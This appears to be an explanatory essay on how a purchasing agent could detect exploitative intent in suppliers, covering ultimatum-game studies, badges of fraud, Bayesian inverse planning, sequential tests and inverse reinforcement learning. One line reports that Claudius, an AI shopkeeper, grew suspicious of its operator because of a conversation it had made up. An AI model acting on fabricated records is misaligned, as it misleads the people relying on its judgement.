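Responders were most likely to reject an 8/2 split when the proposer had passed up an equal (5/5) one. They rejected it less often when the only alternative would have left the proposer with 2, and less often still when the proposer had no better offer to make. When a coin flip chose the offer, the rejection rate in the 5/5 game fell from 60% to 37%. Because a coin has no intentions, the 23-point drop roughly estimates how much the proposer's apparent intent mattered. The remaining 37% suggests that many people also object to the unequal split itself.

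Falk and Fischbacher expressed this pattern as a formula in *A theory of reciprocity* (2006). They had asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of various offers from −100 to +100. The average rating of an 8/2 offer was −72 if the proposer could have chosen any whole-number split, −48 if the only alternative was 2/8, −32 if there was no alternative, and −9 if every alternative was worse for the responder. The less kind the students rated the offer, the more often responders had rejected it in the original experiment.

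In the model, an offer's kindness is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how intentional the offer was. If the proposer keeps 8 and offers 2, the difference is −6. If the proposer could have offered an even split, the multiplier is 1 and the score stays at −6. If every alternative was worse for the responder, the multiplier is a constant reflecting how much that responder dislikes unintended inequality. With a constant of 0.3, the same offer scores −1.8.

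The model is less accurate when the proposer has more than two options. *Reciprocity models revisited* (2024) reports a series of such games with 427 responders in Hamburg. Of these, 57% rejected 8/2 if the only alternative was 5/5, 36% if there was no alternative and 32% if the only alternative was 9/1, broadly as the model predicts. But only 50% rejected 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, 9/1 or 10/0 instead. The model predicts no change from 57%, because the equal split was still available. A supplier could exploit this by listing two absurd prices beside a merely bad one. An agent can avoid the mistake by ignoring any option worse than the one it was offered.

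Responders may not have been judging intent at all. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023) propose in *Ultimatum game* that people reject an offer to push the proposer towards a better one, and that this makes sense only if the proposer would regret the outcome more than the responder does. Rejecting 8/2 might push a proposer towards 5/5, but there is little hope of pushing anyone towards 2/8. Under this theory, when the alternative was 2/8, a rich responder would reject 8/2 more often than a poor one because they could more easily afford to lose the 2. If responders judge intent, being richer shouldn't make them reject it more. Aleksanyan and colleagues suggest this as a test but don't run it. The coin flip doesn't decide between the theories, because a coin has no intent and rejecting its choice doesn't put pressure on anyone.

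People sometimes reject offers as a tactic. In another of Güney and Newell's experiments, players met the same partner twice and knew that others would hear of their decisions. When the proposer had no alternative, 49% rejected an 8/2 split, compared with 14% in the one-off game. Responders said they wanted to warn proposers against making such offers again. A rejection rate is therefore an imperfect measure of suspicion.

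A bigger problem is that a purchasing agent, unlike the players in these games, can't see all of its counterparty's options, so it has to find out what the laptop supplier could have done instead. One way is to ask for something an honest supplier could easily provide, such as a battery report from ten laptops that the agent picks by serial number. If the supplier has the laptops to hand and refuses, the refusal is something like passing up the 5/5 split. If the laptops are in a sealed container at sea, it is more like the game with no alternative. Falk and Fischbacher's ratings support considering how hard the request is to meet, because their students judged the proposer less harshly when a better offer would have required a large sacrifice.

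### Asking what a liar would gain

A listener can also ask what the speaker would say if they were lying. Oey, Schachner and Vul tested this in *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* (2023). One player drew ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reported how many were red. The other player saw only the report, and could accept it or call it a lie. Both knew roughly what was in the box and which colour earned the first player points. The first player could earn more points by lying but lost points if caught, and the second player lost points for a false accusation.

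Suppose a player draws ten marbles from a large box, reports how many are red, and earns points for red ones. If half the marbles in the box are red, an honest player will draw eight or more red ones only about 5% of the time. If 80% are red, this will happen about 68% of the time. A report of eight red marbles therefore deserves more doubt when only half the marbles in the box are red. If the player earns points for blue marbles instead, they have little reason to make up a high number of reds.

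The players reasoned this way. Those who received reports considered both the contents of the box and the sender's incentives when deciding what to challenge. Liars avoided the most profitable lie and chose numbers that the other player might believe. In a second experiment, liars adjusted their reports to what their audience believed about the box, even when they knew those beliefs were wrong.

This shows the method's weakness as well as its value, because a liar who reasons the same way will tell a modest lie. The method also penalises honest people who have had a lucky draw. Everyone in the game knows the payoffs, whereas a purchasing agent has to estimate the supplier's costs. If the agent doesn't know that the supplier's minimum price is $250, it can't tell that admitting to worn batteries would end the sale.

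When the laptop supplier says that the batteries are new, the agent learns little from the claim alone, because an honest supplier and a fraudster would both say so. Every supplier wants to make a sale, so a motive to lie isn't much evidence either. The agent would learn more if the supplier admitted that 12 of the 100 batteries were worn, because that would cost the supplier money. A cunning supplier might still admit to a few bad batteries so that the agent believes what it says about the rest.

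### Suspicion as a state of suspended judgement

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) tried to define the state of mind between first doubting someone and reaching a judgment about them. *The Construct of State Suspicion*, which concerns people who deal with computers and automated systems, defines suspicion as the simultaneous occurrence of uncertainty, a perception that someone may mean harm, and increased mental activity.

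The definition separates suspicion from similar states. A buyer who can't understand a technical specification is uncertain and thinking hard, but doesn't suspect anyone. A buyer who receives another invoice from a known fraudster expects harm, but has nothing to work out and can refuse to pay. Suspicion also differs from distrust, which is a settled expectation, because a suspicious person hasn't made up their mind yet.

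Bobko and colleagues based this definition on a review of earlier research, not on an experiment of their own. Read strictly, it excludes someone who feels strongly that a deal is wrong but hasn't thought much about it, which seems odd. Thinking harder also doesn't guarantee a better answer when there are no new facts to consider.

An agent should record uncertainty and suspected ill intent separately, because a single "risk score" would hide the difference. If it is unsure about the batteries but has no sign of bad intent, it can ask a technical question. If it also has signs of bad intent, it should look for evidence that the supplier doesn't control. The agent also has to consider whether it caused the uncertainty itself. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, became suspicious of Andon Labs because of a conversation that it had made up.

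### The fear of being duped

In *Feeling Duped* (2007), Vohs, Baumeister and Chin examined why losing money to a fraudster feels different from losing it to bad luck. They argue that people feel duped when someone has treated them unfairly and they have helped it happen, for instance by agreeing to the deal. Victims are angry at the other person but also blame themselves. Vohs and colleagues half-jokingly call the fear of feeling like a "sucker" sugrophobia. They suggest that it makes people watch for deception, but can also make them avoid deals that would have been good for them. Their paper reviews research and proposes a theory, so it doesn't measure how often the fear prevents a loss.

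The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues in Japan found signs that distrustful people are easier to fool than trusting people, contrary to what many assume. In one experiment, strangers talked for half an hour and then played a game in which each could cooperate with another player or take advantage of them. Participants who generally trusted other people were better at predicting what the others would do. In a separate study, trusting people also responded more strongly to information that a particular person was untrustworthy.

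In four studies reported in *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019), Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that people tended to expect cynics to be cleverer than others. In three more, which used data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skills. More capable people were cynical mainly in places where cynicism was warranted, while less capable people were cynical everywhere.

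Neither set of findings proves that distrust makes people worse judges. The second measured general ability, not lie detection, and both compare people who may differ in other ways. Cynicism might be a sensible precaution for people who already struggle to tell who is honest. But Yamagishi suggested that distrust could do harm because people who avoid strangers get less practice at judging them. Someone who rejects a supplier also seldom learns whether it was honest, so they can go on being wrong without noticing.

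The same could happen to a purchasing agent whose principal tells it to suspect everyone. It would avoid some frauds, but it would learn little from the suppliers it turned away, and its lower losses would make the policy look successful. A more useful equivalent of the self-blame that Vohs and colleagues describe is for the agent's designers to ask, after a loss, which of the agent's decisions made it possible, such as paying before it had a battery report, and to change that step.

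### Badges of fraud

English judges inferred intent from circumstances as early as 1601, in *Twyne's Case*. Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor, who had sued him. During the lawsuit, Pierce secretly transferred everything he owned, worth £300, to Twyne. He then kept the goods, sold some of them, and sheared and marked the sheep as if they were still his. A law of 1571 banned transfers meant to keep property from creditors, but Pierce could say he was only paying a genuine debt.

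The court ruled the transfer fraudulent and listed the circumstances that showed it, which lawyers call badges of fraud. Pierce had given away everything, even his clothes, but kept using it as his own. He had made the transfer in secret and during a lawsuit. The document also included a declaration that the transfer was honest, which the court found suspicious because honest documents don't usually need one.

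Most American states now have a statutory list of "badges of fraud", which are signs that a debtor meant to cheat creditors. The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law for the states, lists eleven, including a transfer to a relative or another insider, concealment, a recent lawsuit or threat of one, a price well below the property's value, and continued control of the property after the transfer. Courts may consider other factors too. One badge is seldom enough, but several together can support a finding of fraud unless the debtor has a convincing explanation.

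This is probably the easiest human method to write into software, because the circumstances are mostly on record. A purchasing agent would need a different list, since the legal one covers debtors who hide property, not sellers who lie. The agent's list might include a new bank account just before payment is due, a request to keep the deal secret from colleagues, pressure to pay before an inspection, and a reference from a company with the same owner as the seller.

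Badges of fraud can mislead an agent that treats each one as separate evidence. A laptop supplier that is closing down may honestly need to sell its whole stock, at a low price, in a hurry, and through a relative's bank account. An agent that gave one point for each would count a single cause four times. Courts deal with this problem by letting the debtor explain, and an agent can do the same by asking the supplier why it is in a hurry and checking the answer. Another problem is that a fraudster who knows the badges can avoid them.

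### Signs that an agent could observe

| Mechanism | What an agent could observe | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust until triggered | A contradiction, an unusual motive to lie, or a third party's warning | Misses any lie that sets off no trigger |
| Checking claims and sources | Whether independent records confirm a claim, and how the counterparty would know | Fails if the counterparty controls the records |
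| Looking for rule-breakers | Benefits taken although the condition was not met | Mistakes an accident for cheating |
| Alternatives passed up | Refusal to provide cheap proof, or better terms for similar customers | Guesses wrongly what the counterparty could have offered |
| What a liar would gain | The profit from a false claim, and how unusual the claim would be if true | Doubts honest good news and accepts modest lies |
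| Suspended judgement | What is still unknown, recorded separately from signs of bad intent | Blames the counterparty for errors in the agent's own records |
| Fear of being duped | Past losses, and the step that made each one possible | Rejects good deals and never learns that they were good |
| Badges of fraud | Secrecy, haste, a late change of bank account, or hidden links between companies | Counts one innocent cause several times |

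## Calculating the probability of exploitative intent

When several signs of exploitative intent appear together, an agent can use inverse planning to combine them into a probability. Inverse planning starts with the counterparty's actions and looks for goals that would explain them, the reverse of finding actions that would achieve a given goal.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this as a theory of how people understand one another. In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot representing an alien move through a simple maze towards one of three places marked A, B and C. The video stopped partway, and they rated how likely each destination was. When the alien went round a wall that had a gap in it, people rated B less likely than when the wall was solid. The paper's model also gave B a lower probability, because an alien bound for B would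 have taken the short cut through the gap. Responders in the ultimatum game reason similarly when they hold an 8/2 offer against someone who could have offered 5/5.

### From goals to predicted actions

In a hypothetical example of the calculation, the firm that wants 100 refurbished laptops gets an offer from a supplier it has never used. The supplier asks for $200 a laptop, paid in advance, while others charge $280 to $320.

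The agent begins by listing types, which are hypotheses about the supplier's goals and knowledge. An honest supplier is closing down and has working laptops to sell. It could get $150 each from a liquidator, so it gains $50 on every laptop the firm buys. An exploitative supplier knows that its laptops don't work and are worth $50 each as scrap, so it gains $150 on each. For now, "honest" includes suppliers who are mistaken.

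An agent doesn't need to include an exploitative type in its model of every party. Ružejnikov and Guy (2025) point out in *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions* that one party can intend to help or harm another only if their goals overlap, meaning that some of the same situations matter to both. A courier on a flat fee is paid the same whether or not the laptops work. But a buyer and a seller both care about the price, so this condition will rule out exploitative intent for few of the parties that an agent pays.

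Next, the agent predicts what each type would do. Suppose it asks for a diagnostic report on ten laptops that it picks by serial number. The report costs the supplier $200 in staff time. If the supplier refuses, the firm has a 50% chance of buying anyway. The honest supplier expects to gain $4,800 by sending the report and $2,500 by refusing. The exploitative supplier would lose the sale if it sent a truthful report, so it expects to lose $200 by sending one and to gain $7,500 by refusing.

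Real suppliers don't always choose the most profitable option, so the agent needs to predict a probability. The usual formula is the softmax rule:

P(a | t) = exp(β × U(a, t)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × U(b, t)) over every available action b]

P(a | t) is the probability that a supplier of type t takes action a, and U(a, t) is what that type expects to gain from the action, in thousands of dollars. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. β measures how reliably the supplier picks the option it expects to gain most from. If β is 0, it chooses at random.

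With β at 1, exp(4.8) is about 121.5 and exp(2.5) is about 12.2, so the honest supplier refuses with a probability of 12.2 ÷ 133.7, or 9%. The exploitative supplier almost always refuses. Dividing the exploitative supplier's probability of refusing by the honest supplier's gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a refusal is from an exploitative supplier than from an honest one.

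| β | Honest supplier refuses | Exploitative supplier refuses | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 98% | 4 |
| 1 | 9% | Almost 100% | 11 |
| 2 | 1% | Almost 100% | 100 |

The same refusal can therefore be weak or overwhelming evidence, depending on the value of β, which the agent has to guess. A high β implies that an honest supplier would hardly ever refuse a request that was in its interest, but small firms lose emails and misread requests. The agent should assume a low β unless it has seen how reliably such suppliers respond.

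Finally, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(t | a) = P(a | t) × P(t) ÷ [the sum of P(a | s) × P(s) over every type s]

P(t) is the agent's prior probability for type t, before it saw action a, and P(t | a) is the probability afterwards. With only two types, odds are easier to work with. The agent multiplies the odds that the supplier is exploitative by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

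### Three signs from a new supplier

Suppose that 2% of new suppliers are exploitative and that the agent notices three warning signs. It can't confirm the supplier's references, the supplier suddenly announces a deadline, and the price is far below the market rate. All the percentages here are invented too.

| Sign | Exploitative suppliers | Honest suppliers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
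| References that the agent can't confirm | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Sudden deadline | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Price far below market | 40% | 5% | 8 |

A prior of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The references raise the odds to 6 to 49, or a probability of 11%. The deadline raises the probability to 23%, and the price raises it to 71%. The three ratios multiply to 120, so the final odds are 120 to 49.

Counting suppliers gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 new suppliers, 200 are exploitative and 9,800 are honest. About 24 of the exploitative ones show all three signs (60% of 200 is 120, half of that is 60, and 40% of 60 is 24). About 10 of the honest ones also show all three. Of the 34 suppliers that show the same signs as this one, 24 are exploitative, or 71%.

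The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the references had checked out, the ratio would have been 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44, and the agent would have lowered its estimate of the chance that the supplier was exploitative. A supplier with none of the three signs would have about a 0.4% chance of being exploitative.

### Two signs with one cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs occur independently within each type of supplier. Honest suppliers would then combine a deadline with a very low price in only 1% of deals (20% of 5%). But a clearance sale produces both at once. If the two signs occur together in 4% of honest deals, and exploitative suppliers still combine them in 20%, their joint ratio is 5 instead of 20. Multiplying by 6 for the references gives 30, and the probability of exploitative intent falls from 71% to 38%.

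The correction also makes the deadline evidence against exploitative intent. With only the references and the low price, the ratio would be 48 and the probability 49%. The deadline lowers the probability to 38%, because four in five honest suppliers with a very low price also set a deadline, but only half of the exploitative ones do. A checklist that adds a point for every deadline would wrongly raise the supplier's risk score here.

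The agent should plan with the 38% probability of exploitative intent instead of assuming the supplier is honest. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) reports that, in simulated driving, a robot car that acted on its single best guess about another driver's intentions made overconfident moves at a junction. At times both cars tried to enter together and had to brake. A car that planned with the full range of probabilities drove more safely. For a purchasing agent, paying $20,000 in advance would be reckless at a 38% probability of exploitation, even though the supplier is more likely to be honest.

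### Where the percentages could come from

The best source for a prior is a record of similar deals. If 200 of a marketplace's last 10,000 new suppliers cheated someone, 2% is a reasonable starting point for the next one. The agent still has to decide which deals are similar, because new suppliers who ask for payment in advance may cheat more often than new suppliers in general. With the same three signs, a prior of 0.5% would give a final probability of 13%, and a prior of 5% would give 61%.

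The agent can estimate likelihoods from the same records, but fraud is rare, so the counts are small. Suppose the 60% for unconfirmed references came from three of five known frauds. By a standard statistical estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, which would put the final probability between 13% and 49%. Some frauds also go unnoticed, so the deals recorded as honest will include some with exploitative suppliers.

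If there are no useful records, the agent can predict likelihoods from goals, as it did for the diagnostic report. Baker and colleagues observe that if we assume people act fairly rationally, we can predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations without many past examples. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, compared this approach with one that learned from surface cues. The researchers showed 20 adults short animations in which a large character might be helping a small one reach a flower or a tree, hindering it, or going somewhere itself. They fitted the cue-based model to people's answers using ten measurements, such as the distance between the characters.

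Overall, the two models matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for cues (1 would be a perfect match). But the cue-based model was much worse at telling helping from hindering. When the researchers fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42, and it did no better when they swapped the two sets of scenes. A fraud checklist fitted to laptop suppliers might similarly fail on a sales agent or a freight company.

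More recent work supports the planning approach. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* tested a model on scenes in which one character moved boxes into or out of another's way. The model's inferences about the mover's intentions correlated with people's at 0.93. Both studies used simple cartoons and measured agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about real suppliers.

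A purchasing agent would also have to change the goals in these models. Ullman and colleagues describe a hinderer as someone who values another's success negatively. For most fraudsters the buyer's loss is only a side effect, so it is better to model an exploitative supplier as indifferent to the buyer's gain or loss and able to profit from the buyer's false beliefs.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian calculation but uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given goal and belief would be to take each action. A purchasing agent could ask the model how often an honest supplier with a warehouse full of laptops would refuse to test ten of them. The answer would be based on what people have written about suppliers, which may not match how suppliers behave.

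All these sources are weak for a new kind of counterparty, such as a sales agent built on a model released last month. There are no past deals to count, and behavior that signaled exploitative intent in earlier counterparties may not signal it in this one. For example, if the agent attaches a deadline to every offer, whether or not its owner is honest, the buyer can't infer intent from the deadline.

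The right type may also be missing from the agent's list, and Bayes' rule can't assign probability to a type that isn't listed. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this by using the evidence to generate hypotheses. Its model infers which word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. When the person puts "i" on top of "n", the model proposes "pink", and it revises its guess as more blocks move. A purchasing agent could similarly add "is reselling stolen goods" to its list if the serial numbers don't match the supplier's invoices. It should also reserve some probability for "something else", so that evidence that fits none of the listed types doesn't force it to accuse or clear the supplier.

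### When to stop gathering evidence

At 38%, the agent could keep asking questions, but each question takes time, and an honest supplier may lose patience. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across a similar problem while working as statistical analysts for the US government during the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how it led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding when to stop collecting data.

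The agent keeps a running product of its likelihood ratios, starting at 1. The stopping rule, which TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* sets out formally, uses an upper threshold A and a lower threshold B. If the product reaches A, the agent concludes that the supplier is exploitative. If the product falls to B, it concludes that the supplier is honest. In between, it gathers more evidence. The thresholds follow approximately from the error rates that the firm is willing to accept:

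A = (1 − m) ÷ f

B = m ÷ (1 − f)

Here f is the share of honest suppliers the agent would wrongly flag, and m is the share of exploitative suppliers it would miss. The right rates depend on what each error costs. If the firm accepts an f of 1% and an m of 10%, A is 90 and B is about 0.1.

The three signs give a product of 30, so the agent should keep going. If it had treated them as independent, it would have reached 120 and stopped. Asking for the diagnostic report would probably settle the matter, and one well-chosen request like this can be more informative than many vague ones. With β at 1, a refusal would multiply the product by 11, to 330. An honest supplier is about 2,000 times more likely to provide the report than an exploitative one, so receiving the report would reduce the product to about 0.015, provided that the supplier can't forge it.

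Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. When the test reaches the upper threshold, the agent still has to include the prior to calculate the probability that the supplier is exploitative. Among 10,000 new suppliers, a test with these error rates would flag 180 of the 200 exploitative ones and 98 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only 65% of the flagged suppliers would be exploitative, not 99%.

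The proof also assumes that the agent is choosing between two exactly specified hypotheses, but exploitative suppliers behave in many different ways. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) warns that the agent loses the strict guarantee if it compares honesty with whichever version of exploitation best fits the evidence.

Newer tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen limit, f, no matter when the agent decides to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 1 ÷ f, which is 100 for a limit of 1%. If the supplier is honest, multiplying by each likelihood ratio is like making a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, no matter how they decide when to quit. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a similar running ratio on step-by-step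 records of AI agents' work to spot failing runs early.

These guarantees are only as accurate as the percentages used to calculate them. For example, an agent that didn't know about clearance sales would flag more honest suppliers than the 1% its principal had agreed to.

### One action, many explanations

Even with accurate percentages, the buyer couldn't tell from a seller's refusal alone why it won't lower its price. Suppose the firm also needs spare batteries, and a seller won't accept less than $60 each. The seller may have paid $20 and be holding out for a large profit, or it may have paid $55 and have almost no room to lower the price.

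The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research on inferring what someone wants from what they do. It represents their goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that the same behaviour can be the best choice under many different reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward function that scores every outcome zero. No choice is then better than any other, so this reward function fits any behaviour.

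Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the explanation that the person wants nothing, but it doesn't show what the battery seller paid. If the buyer will pay $60, holding out earns the seller $10 more than accepting $50, no matter what the seller paid for the battery.

Ng and Russell also assumed that the person behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They divided a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns goals into actions. They then proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A supplier that delivers 100 working laptops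 may want to deliver them and be good at its job, or it may want to cheat the firm but always do the opposite of what would help it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the incompetent cheat, even though that explanation sounds needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the good supplier into the incompetent cheat only requires reversing both the goal and the planner, which adds very little to the program's length. Other absurd explanations are among the shortest of all, such as a supplier whose only goal is to do exactly what it does.

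Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally, that a sensible account of a real person is longer than these absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. They call this a conjecture. But even if the conjecture is wrong, an observer couldn't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Observing the supplier more wouldn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the supplier would do in every situation.

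That assumption makes the result less of a problem for a purchasing agent. A supplier who wants to cheat but would deliver working laptops in every possible situation is still a good supplier. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that must identify people's goals correctly because they act on them, whereas a purchasing agent mainly has to predict what the supplier will do. The ambiguity matters to the agent when different explanations fit every deal so far but lead to different predictions about the next one.

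In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out when an AI system enters a new setting. They assume the system always does what it thinks best and correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where people have watched it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. An observer can't tell from its records which one it would give to patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure, because its behaviour so far fits two different explanations of how the disease works.

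Watching the system in several settings narrows the possibilities. An observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that, under one common definition of fairness, behaviour alone can never show that a system intends to be unfair.

This limits what a good record can prove to the firm. A supplier that has filled twenty orders of $500 each has shown how it behaves when it could steal $500. That record is weaker evidence about how it would handle a $20,000 order paid in advance, because an honest supplier and a cheat waiting for a large payment could have exactly the same record up to that point.

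### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they suggest building such assumptions into software. The softmax rule already includes the assumption that people usually do what serves their goals. This rules out a counterparty that wants to cheat but always does the opposite. The assumption is sensible for businesses, since a firm that regularly acted against its own goals wouldn't last long.

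A wrong assumption about how a counterparty chooses its actions can make the agent confidently mistaken. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred goals become wrong. The softmax rule can cope with random slips but not systematic ones, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges. If a single software error adds the same wrong charge to twelve of a supplier's invoices, the rule treats them as twelve separate choices to overcharge.

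Some models represent why people make mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) assumes that people plan only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) builds on this and gives the example of someone who gets locked out because they didn't think to bring their keys. A supplier that promises delivery by Friday without checking its stock makes the same kind of mistake. An agent that allows for short-sighted planning won't take the broken promise as a sign that the supplier never meant to deliver.

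An agent could also learn how goals lead to behaviour from cases where the goals are known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. A marketplace could use old disputes in which a court or an investigator established what the seller had intended. Those cases would overrepresent careless cheats, who are easier to catch.

### Changing the situation

A buyer can also learn about a seller's goals by changing the situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if people follow a version of the softmax rule, observing them in two sufficiently different situations is enough to recover their reward function, apart from a constant that makes no difference. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three situations. Varied situations help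 only if the observer already has a good idea of how goals lead to actions, so these results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any planner at all.

In the battery deal, the agent could say that it has another offer and will pay $50 or leave. A seller that paid $20 would gain $30 by accepting, while one that paid $55 would lose $5. Under the softmax rule with β at 0.1 per dollar, the first seller refuses 5% of the time and the second 62%. A refusal is about 13 times as likely if the battery cost the seller $55 as if it cost $20.

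This depends on the seller believing the ultimatum. Suppose the seller that paid $20 thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is bluffing and will come back and pay $60. Refusing is then worth $32 on average, slightly more than the $30 from accepting, so it refuses 55% of the time. The agent now learns almost nothing about the seller's costs from a refusal. The test works better if the agent can prove that it has another offer.

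### Telling a lie from a mistake

Accidents make beliefs and intentions harder to infer. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) analyses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which chance sometimes reverses a player's choice. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The paper shows that after one defection, an accident is the more likely explanation only if the observer's confidence in the other player's good intentions was already greater than 1 minus the error rate.

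Suppose that 5% of an honest supplier's deliveries go wrong by accident, and that 5% of a cheat's deliveries accidentally go right. A bad delivery is then more likely to be an accident than cheating only if the firm was already more than 95% sure that the supplier was honest. If it was 98% sure, there is a 72% chance that the first bad delivery was an accident. After a second, the chance that both were accidents is 12%, assuming that one accident doesn't make another more likely. But a wrong address in the supplier's system could spoil both deliveries, so the agent should find out what went wrong the first time before it counts the second.

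Reasoning about accidents can also backfire. In Mahadew and Shock's simulations, it gave a player a consistent advantage against an opponent that copied the player's last move. But when both players reasoned this way and the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, cooperation fell to 25%, because each player's retaliation gave the other more reason to suspect hostility. A buying agent and a selling agent that both watched for bad intent could ruin an honest deal in the same way.

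A false claim may be an honest mistake, even if the counterparty meant to make it. In the laptop deal, suppose that 2% of new suppliers are exploitative, 8% are mistaken about what they are selling, and 90% are honest and correct. The agent orders a sample laptop, and it doesn't work. If 90% of exploitative suppliers, 90% of mistaken ones and 1% of the rest would send a sample that doesn't work, the probability that this supplier is exploitative rises from 2% to 18%, and the probability that it is mistaken rises from 8% to 73%.

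A faulty laptop is equally likely under both explanations, so testing more laptops leaves a mistake four times as likely as a lie. Even if all 100 were faulty, the probability of exploitation couldn't rise above 20%.

To refine this estimate, the agent needs evidence about what the supplier knew. Baker and colleagues sketch a more general version of their model in which people's beliefs depend on what they have been able to see. Suppose the agent finds that the supplier had listed the same serial numbers elsewhere as "for parts only". If 30% of exploitative suppliers have such a listing and only 1% of the others do, perhaps because of a clerical error, the probability of exploitation rises from 18% to 87%. Test records, repair invoices and earlier complaints about the same stock can also help, because they show what the supplier could have learned before it made the claim.

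## Counterparties that disguise their intent

The warning signs in the supplier example are useful only because exploitative suppliers show them more often than honest ones do. A supplier that knows what the agent looks for can reduce that difference. Suppose exploitative suppliers learn to set sudden deadlines and offer very low prices only as often as honest suppliers do. The likelihood ratios for those two signs then fall to 1, so only the unconfirmed references still count as evidence of exploitation. If the signs are independent, a supplier that shows all three now has an 11% chance of being exploitative, down from 71%.

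| Signs on which exploitative suppliers match honest ones | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of exploitative intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 71% |
| Deadline | 48 | 49% |
| Price | 15 | 23% |
| Deadline and price | 6 | 11% |
| All three | 1 | 2% |

An agent that keeps using the old ratios will still calculate a 71% chance that a supplier with all three signs is dishonest, although only about one in nine of these suppliers now is. For a supplier with none of the signs, it will calculate 0.4% when the true figure is 0.9%.

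A fraudster sometimes has to give up an advantage to imitate an honest counterparty. Dropping a deadline gives the firm more time to make enquiries, and raising a price drives away buyers looking for a bargain. The reliability of a sign of honesty therefore depends on how much a fraudster loses by faking it.

### Cheap and costly signs

A sign of effort becomes less useful when it is easy to produce, as happened with cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the site gave members on some of its paid plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for a specific job in one click. Until then, a letter tailored to the job had suggested that the applicant had put some effort into it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million applications and found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the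 launch. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it.

Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site and were harder to fake. The correlation between replies and these scores rose by 22%. This may have made it harder for newcomers to get started. The tool may not be the only cause, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

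Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. A purchasing agent faces a similar problem with suppliers' messages. A fluent, well-researched offer used to take some effort, but a fraudster can now produce thousands.

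*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem in general terms. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, reads the rule and can change what Jury will see, at a cost. Jury wants to judge Contestant as it was before the change. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes the change only if the cost is less than 2.

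For example, a school might select pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

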